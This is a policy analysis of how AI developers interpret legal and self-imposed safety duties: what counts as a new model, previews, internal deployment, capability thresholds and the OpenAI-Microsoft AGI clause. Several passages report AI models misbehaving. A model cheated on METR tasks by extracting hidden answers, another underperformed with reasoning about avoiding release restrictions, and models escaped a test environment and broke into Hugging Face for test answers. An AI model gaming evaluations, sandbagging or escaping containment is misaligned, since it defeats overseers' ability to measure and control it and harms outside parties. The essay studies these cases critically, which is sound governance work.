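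This broad idea of a model prevents a provider from resetting the count, but it may also give some models more time to comply. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, and the Commission says this deadline covers them throughout their lifecycle. Suppose a developer released a model in May 2025, then used reinforcement learning in 2026 to make it much stronger and gave it a new name. On the Commission's reading it is still the same model, so the developer appears to have until August 2027. A competitor that reached the same ability in 2026 with a new pre-training run would have to comply immediately.

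When another company modifies a model, the Commission instead relies on the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a product that has undergone important changes may count as new. If a second company spent half the original compute on modifying the May 2025 model, it would become the provider of a new model, whereas the original developer could do the same work without creating one. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a court might not accept this difference. A long series of versions from one old training run would also be weak evidence of a developer's motive, since in 2025 reinforcement learning on an existing model was often the cheapest way to improve it.

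The same question arises in a 2026 case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had no summary of its training content. If Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna came from one pre-training run, Luna's summary may cover both, in which case OpenAI avoided no duty. If Sol had its own run, OpenAI owed a second summary. The names and release dates don't settle this, but OpenAI's training records would, and the Commission has the power to request them.

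California requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. But Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law doesn't define which changes require updated disclosures between regular reports. A developer that improves a model every week could argue that no single update was substantial.

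### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3, a reasoning model that already had a system card.

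No law required a system card at the time. The European duties began that August, and California's SB 53 was not yet law. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new releases, but only for models more powerful than the industry's frontier. OpenAI's explanation fits that wording. It is also reasonable for dangerous abilities, because a weaker model is unlikely to give a criminal much that a stronger one doesn't. It is less convincing for the rest of a system card, which reports how often a model deceives users or follows harmful instructions, because a model that is weaker overall can still behave worse in these ways.

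OpenAI therefore departed from a voluntary practice but did not avoid a legal duty. The same explanation would be a weak defense under current law. California's definition depends on training compute, so a model can be a frontier model even if its developer sells a stronger one, and the developer must produce a report on each. In Europe, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold would have to make the argument to the Commission and meet the duties in the meantime.

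### Previews and experimental releases

The AI Act has no separate category for a "preview" or "experimental" model. Its duties start when a provider places a model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, a download, or a chatbot on a website. A free experimental model that anyone in the EU can use through a website chatbot fits the last example.

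The Commission's examples don't mention previews by name, so a developer could try to rely on the exclusion for models used in research, development or prototyping. That exclusion ends when the model reaches the market. It would plausibly cover a prototype shared with a few outside researchers for testing. It would be hard to extend to a public release, even one that brings in useful feedback, and harder still if customers pay.

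Calling a preview a release can also help or hurt a provider, depending on the date. A provider that released a preview in July 2025 would want it to count as a release, because the model would then qualify for the 2027 deadline, while a provider that released its first preview in September 2025 would not want it to count. If the Commission applies its examples consistently, neither provider can choose whether its preview counts.

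California's SB 53 leaves slightly more room, because a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A closed test with selected partners would probably fall under this exception, and the developer could put off its transparency report until a wider release. A preview that people use for ordinary work would be hard to describe as mainly an evaluation.

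Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting those commitments.

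As with GPT-4.1, no law required a report. But Google had made the same promise to the White House as OpenAI, and it applied much more clearly to a model that Google presented as its best. Neither that promise nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for a report, so Google could say that it hadn't breached them, even if it was late by other people's standards. For those three weeks, people could use the model without the information a card would have given them. Labeling a model experimental doesn't have to mean releasing it without a card, since Anthropic published a system card in 2026 for a model it named Claude Mythos Preview.

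### Who becomes the provider after a modification

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. *General-purpose AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model using well below a third of that compute and puts it into its own branded chatbot. The company is the provider of the chatbot but, under the Commission's approach, doesn't become the provider of the model.

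A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model's training used. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. The table applies the rule to two invented models.

| Original model's training compute | Modifier knows or can estimate it | Modifier becomes the provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 2 × 10^25 |
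| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For the smaller model, the limit is about 90 times lower if the modifier doesn't know its training compute. A developer that keeps this figure secret, even for ordinary commercial reasons, can shift duties onto its customers, so they have a reason to ask for it.

The one-third rule also lets two companies jointly pass a threshold that neither passes alone. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company modifies it with another 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. The second company used just under a third of the original compute, so it isn't the provider, and the first company's total is still 9 × 10^24. Neither has to notify the Commission, though the first company would have crossed the threshold if it had done all the work itself. The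 Commission's draft guidelines, which added the two amounts together, would have covered this case along with the minor changes that Microsoft worried about.

The Commission has some ways to respond. Work that the second company does on behalf of the first counts toward the first company's total. The one-third figure is indicative, so the Commission could find that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. It can also designate the modified model as posing a systemic risk. When one company fine-tunes a model through another's service, the Commission considers who controls the weights. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office discussed operational control again in a 2026 list of answers for companies.

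A third is still a high limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In Epoch AI's illustration of reasoning training, later training that used a tenth of the pre-training compute took the place of a roughly tenfold larger pre-training run. This suggests that a modifier could greatly improve a model while staying far below a third. Yew and colleagues describe a similar incentive in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, where a company that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's duties. The company might steer the system with written instructions instead of further training, even if the effect is the same, because it could then argue that the modification was not substantial.

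A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself.

A contract can also move the provider's duties to another company. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to another American firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The developer is normally the model's provider under the AI Act, but if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Commission treats the firm that sells the product as the provider. That firm may know little about how the developer trained the model. The developer gives up legitimate European sales under this arrangement, so the exclusion suits a company that wasn't planning to sell there anyway.

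A rich company can't avoid California's heavier duties by placing its models in a new subsidiary, because the state counts affiliates' revenue.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release. According to Kwon and Casper, this matters for safety because staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do.

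Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the AI Act covers such use. The argument against coverage starts from the Act's wording. The Act covers an AI system, meaning a finished product with its tools and interface, when a company puts it into service, even for its own use. For a general-purpose model, the Act mentions only placing on the market, and the exclusion for research, development and prototyping applies until then.

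Pistillo's most persuasive reply is that, to be useful to staff, a model needs software that gives it tools and permissions, and the two together form an AI system. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Most internal models would then fall under the Act. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly cover narrow systems used inside companies but leave out the more capable general-purpose ones.

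The same recital, however, exempts a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines likewise count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot on sale in Europe could well be essential. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's code. A model that suggests experiments for a successor years from release is harder to classify, though it may matter more for safety.

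A developer might also claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because it covers only AI that a company develops and uses solely for that purpose. To separate scientific from product-oriented research, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. A small model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a system that finds more efficient ways to use the company's chips would not. He admits that scale is an uncertain guide, since CERN's particle collider is enormous but is used for scientific research.

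A company can also choose where its staff use a system. Pistillo argues that the Act may reach a foreign developer whose staff in Europe use an internal system or its output. A company that limited both to staff outside Europe would have a stronger case that the Act doesn't apply to it.

California's law directly covers internal use. A large developer must normally send the state a summary of internal-use risk every three months, and its safety framework must cover the same risks. It must also review its safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define that word. If 200 researchers use a model every day for a month, the developer first decides whether the use is extensive. The state receives only a summary, without the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check it, though the law protects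 some employees who report problems. New York's law, as Kwon and Casper describe it, adds a register of developers that doesn't list their internal systems. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let regulators act only after an external release.

Kwon and Casper also find that a public release gives a regulator a date on which to ask for documents, whereas a company can retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools every day. A developer that delays a release therefore delays the California transparency report and, on the narrower reading of the AI Act, all the European duties except notification, which can fall due before training begins. Most such delays need no special explanation, because careful developers also have their own staff try a model before selling it. An outsider who saw only the release date could not tell whether a developer had delayed to test the model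 or to avoid the rules.

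## Capability thresholds that developers judge for themselves

A regulator could check a training compute figure or a release date against the company's own records. Dangerous capability is harder to check, because the developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. The thresholds in company safety frameworks are mostly verbal descriptions, such as a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and someone has to judge whether the test scores fit the description.

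### How test results become a declared level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

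OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. Staff report the results, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment", so the scores inform the decision but don't determine it. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

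OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without its advice. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Most people who know a model well, and so are well placed to judge it, work for the company that made it. But OpenAI can declare that a model is below a threshold without the agreement of anyone outside the company, and the people who decide would also be held responsible if the product were delayed.

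### Choosing the tests and counting the results

OpenAI's assessment of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows how many small choices go into one capability level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three cybersecurity tests: puzzles from professional hacking competitions; CVE-Bench, in which the model must find and exploit flaws in real web applications; and Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated attacks on a computer network. OpenAI treats good results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so one weak result can keep a model below the threshold.

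GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, stayed below High because OpenAI judged it not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, it scored 87 per cent against 90 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. The gap on Cyber Range was much wider, at 8 scenarios against 12, and the advisory group could consider all the evidence. Even so, a developer that wanted a lower rating could have pointed to a narrow miss on one test.

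The rule for counting attempts also affects the result. OpenAI counts a Cyber Range scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If a model's chance of success in one attempt is 5 per cent, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 per cent. This rule suits a safety test, since an attacker can also try many times, but a developer could defend a stricter rule by saying that it measures reliability.

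Missing results can also change a score. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a combined Cyber Range score of 47 per cent, or 7 of 15 scenarios. Four of the 15 were new, and OpenAI's table shows no result for that model on any of them. It scored 64 per cent on the other 11.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions about biological weapons correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its score is 50 per cent if refusals count as failures and 80 per cent if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the second method to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a user who got past the refusals might get the answers. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 per cent of the time, so the choice of method could make a substantial difference to its score.

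Different tests of the same skill can also give conflicting results. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex with up to 1,000 steps per challenge and told it to continue whenever it gave up. The model solved 86 per cent of Irregular's simulated network attacks but none of the challenges in its CyScenarioBench test, which requires multi-stage attacks. OpenAI rated the model High, although it could have cited the zero as a reason for a lower rating.

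OpenAI's framework calls for strong elicitation, with testers using the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. The rules are sensible, but terms like "best presently-available" let testers decide when to stop looking for improvements. An outsider who sees only the score can't easily tell whether another month of work would have raised it.

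Developers can also make a model score below its real ability, and a model may underperform without anyone asking it to. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions, and that some of its written reasoning concerned avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's framework requires testers either to overcome such underperformance or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

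### One model, three time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

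| Treatment of tasks on which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the difference is about a year and a half of progress. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable because the model did not do the task it was given, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding an answer as the same as working it out. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated removes several of the long ones, which are the most informative about a strong model. This is why the confidence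 interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the scoring rule did not decide the level. The rule would have decided it if OpenAI's framework had set a threshold at 50 hours.

METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says they had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality, and that the review did not change its conclusions. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

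### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company can accept that a model has reached a capability level and still dispute which safeguards that level requires. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. For that level, its framework lists safeguards against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

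Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI argued that a model needs the internal safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had included a note about it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

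The framework gives each side some support. Its list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project, since a reader would normally expect a limit on a duty to appear beside the duty. But the next column, which explains the risks, describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the condition after the release.

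The evidence about autonomy matters on either reading, because the framework lets OpenAI satisfy the misalignment requirement by showing that a model can't act autonomously. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The card also describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Those results make it harder to argue that the model lacked autonomy, though they don't prove that it could run a whole attack without direction. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not meet the standard for internal safeguards.

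California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI interpreted the rules in a way that spared it a duty, and it disclosed that interpretation on the day of release. The public record doesn't show that OpenAI believed the model was more autonomous than it said.

The legal question may be harder to raise again. OpenAI now names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires, and says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements. A watchdog that found a breach of the Preparedness Framework would then have to show that OpenAI had also breached the Frontier Governance Framework or made a misleading statement.

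### What counts as Critical

A second dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought that the models had reached the Critical threshold.

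OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Hugging Face break-in could hardly establish the first, because it involved one company, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, noted that the flaws might not have been severe enough. It comes closer to the second, but people could still disagree about whether the company was well defended and whether the attack was new. Johnston thought a plain reading favoured a Critical rating.

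OpenAI did not say whether the models had met the standard. It told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a report. A duty to halt development is most useful in the first few days, though a company might reasonably wait for its investigation to finish. Critics also pointed out that models that reportedly worked for days without direction seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI had not found in GPT-5.3-Codex.

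OpenAI's framework gives two ways to reach its Critical threshold for self-improvement. The first requires AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Even a company that measured its progress honestly would therefore learn that it had met this test only months after the acceleration began. The second, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but leaves more to judgement.

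### Revising a framework as its thresholds come near

Companies can also change the thresholds. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and planned to address it through its usage policies instead. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, remains more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

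The revision also moved long-range autonomy from the tracked abilities to a list of research topics, where it had no formal threshold. The change left OpenAI relying on an ability that it could not measure well, because ten months later its duties for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether the model had that ability. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this. It wrote in 2025 that the threat from long-range autonomy was not yet well enough understood for a formal threshold.

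Some revisions look looser than they are. OpenAI's earlier beta framework allowed release only if a model's risk score was "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a High-capability model with sufficient safeguards. Both versions base the decision on the risk that remains after safeguards, so the new wording did not by itself lower the standard.

Anthropic made a more fundamental change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".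 Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence of the incentive because he worked on the policy. It isn't evidence that Anthropic understated a model's ability, which he denies. His account also offers an argument for the revision, since a company loses much less by admitting that it has crossed a threshold if it no longer has to stop while its rivals continue. However, the admission then obliges it to do less. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's own findings, regards the change as proof that companies will abandon any commitment that becomes inconvenient. She also criticises Anthropic for giving California a separate, less detailed document as its legal framework while the fuller policy remained voluntary.

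Gallagher describes two more cases, at Google and xAI. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then said it had done more. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the Midas Project inferred that the update had been running on that model all along. Google may have tested the update properly, but no evaluation of it was public.

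xAI had a numerical limit. Its framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. One score just below a limit can easily be chance, so it doesn't show that xAI adjusted the model or the test to get there. The decision to exempt the coding model is better documented and mattered more.

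### Anthropic's 26 per cent and the twofold test

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic now bases its AI research threshold on the pace of progress. The newer test may be met later, because a company could probably automate a good deal of junior work before its overall pace of progress doubled. But pace is more closely tied to safety planners' concern that new abilities will arrive faster than people can prepare for them.

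In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This seems to conflict with its other finding, that there was no sustained twofold acceleration in progress attributable to AI, but only that second finding is relevant to the threshold.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the tasks follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

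S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If Claude does 26 per cent of the work (f) ten times faster than people, the overall speedup (S) is about 1.3. Even if Claude did its share instantly, S would be only 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half the work instantly.

The formula leaves out the help that AI gives on work that people still lead. If Claude's share took no time and AI also made the other 74 per cent of the work 1.5 times faster, S would be about 2.03, just over the threshold. But the gain could be smaller, because some research has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, however quickly Claude writes the code. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the time. So 26 per cent is compatible with a doubling or with a much smaller gain, and the company has to measure the pace directly.

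That measurement also requires judgement. Anthropic has to decide what counts as progress, how long an acceleration must last, and how much of it would have happened anyway because the company hired more people and bought more chips. It also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Outsiders can't repeat either assessment without access to the company's records. But Anthropic published the 26 per cent figure, which a company intent on looking less advanced would probably have withheld.

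### Declaring a level without proof

Developers have also treated thresholds as crossed when they could have claimed that the evidence was inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, its first release at that level. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model was that dangerous.

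OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High in cybersecurity but "cannot rule out the possibility". In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model it rated below High, OpenAI had already said it expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

This approach reverses the burden of proof. Weak elicitation and missing tests favour release if a developer must show that a model is dangerous before safeguards apply, but they favour safeguards if it must show that the model is safe. Requiring proof of safety also makes a declaration less informative about what the model can do, because a model that lacks the dangerous capability may receive the same rating as one that has it.

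The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex burdened OpenAI. The company describes months of work by several teams on the safeguards, and outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of them. OpenAI required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity, and it sent some requests to a less capable model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24 per cent of the answers its monitor flagged belonged in the categories it was meant to detect, and the rest were false alarms. These hurt a company that sells coding tools when they block legitimate programmers.

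But while OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse by customers, it read the framework as not requiring the internal safeguards that the Midas Project thought were required. The declaration is good evidence that OpenAI didn't simply choose the lowest level it could defend, but weaker evidence of how it treats each duty that follows from that level.

GPT-6 Astra brought larger costs. In August 2026 OpenAI said that the unreleased model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it declared Astra its first model at that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computation. This would raise the computing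 cost of a $500 million run to about $600 million.

These consequences followed both the break-in at Hugging Face and the assessment of Astra, so the declaration did not cause all of them. Critics were already saying that OpenAI's models had reached Critical when it made the declaration, so staying silent was harder than it had been with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting its framework in mid-August. In the 2025 version, it had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

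A company may benefit from appearing dangerous. In August OpenAI called for California to strengthen its safety law, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and that the request might reassure regulators and investors after the break-in. Such motives could make a company more willing to declare a high capability level, but two weeks without reinforcement learning is a lot to give up for a better reputation.

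## Contracts that turn on a declaration of AGI

When a company declares a dangerous capability under its own safety framework, it bears most of the burden itself. By contrast, under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology from 2019 until 2026 once OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, and it was mainly Microsoft that had a motive to play down OpenAI's systems.

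### The 2019 terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. If so, OpenAI could withhold a model without declaring AGI, and the AGI clause became valuable to OpenAI only as Microsoft's rights grew firmer.

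The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* gives the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the same wording as in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. Under those terms, Microsoft would have kept the older models and lost only AGI itself. Some press accounts from 2025 say a declaration would end Microsoft's access more generally. Losing only AGI would still have hurt Microsoft, since customers mostly want the newest model.

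The board's reading of the definition could have decided whether OpenAI had AGI. Suppose that 40 per cent of all wages pay for physical work, and that an AI system outperforms people at 80 per cent of the rest. The system then outperforms people at 48 per cent of all paid work, just short of "most". If the board leaves out physical work, the figure is 80 per cent and OpenAI has AGI. OpenAI would have had a reason to leave it out, and Microsoft a reason to include it. The board could also have put off the question for as long as OpenAI valued Microsoft's money and computers more than its freedom.

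An early declaration would still have been risky for OpenAI. Microsoft could have sued if it thought the declaration was false, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's cloud to train and run its models. The board also belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was supposed to come before commercial gain.

### A definition in dollars

In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had added a financial test. OpenAI then capped its investors' returns, and according to the passage Willison quotes, it would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same report slightly differently, saying the systems must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate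 the profits. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so both versions rely on The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

The choice between "ability to generate" and "generate" could change the date of a declaration by years. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it had to earn the money, even a profit of $25 billion a year from then on would not have reached $100 billion in total until the end of 2032. If the ability was enough, OpenAI needed only a forecast, and it could have produced an optimistic one whenever it wanted to declare AGI. Microsoft could have responded with a forecast that assumed a price war.

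Actual profits are harder to fake, but both companies could have influenced them. OpenAI could have reached the profit threshold sooner by cutting research, and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI much of its computing, affected OpenAI's profits through the prices it charged. None of this would have changed what the systems could do. A very capable model might also earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The profit test works more like a repayment clause than a measure of capability, because Microsoft's rights would have ended at about the time its investment had paid out in full. That suited Microsoft, which had the most to lose from an early declaration.

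The Decoder also cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration before 2030 than the published terms suggest. That account is hard to reconcile with the reports of Microsoft's worries in the following year.

### The talks of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their partnership so that OpenAI could become a more conventional for-profit company. Fortune (2025) describes the AGI clause as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. By this account, the possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI bargaining power even if it never made one.

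TMCnet, relaying other press reports, wrote that an unpublished OpenAI paper defining five levels of AGI had become a point of friction in the talks. OpenAI had already described a five-level scale of AI progress in 2024, and Fortune (2024) raised the question of which level would count as AGI. One candidate was the fourth, AI that helps with inventions.

A scale of this kind is a poor fit for a contract that requires a yes-or-no answer. Microsoft could have cited a low rating of current systems as evidence against a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI could have cited a high one in favour. Research on how to measure capability would then have become evidence in a commercial dispute, which is a reason to keep it private. The press reports don't establish that OpenAI held the paper back for that reason, and companies leave many drafts unpublished.

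### The expert panel

The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), it would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

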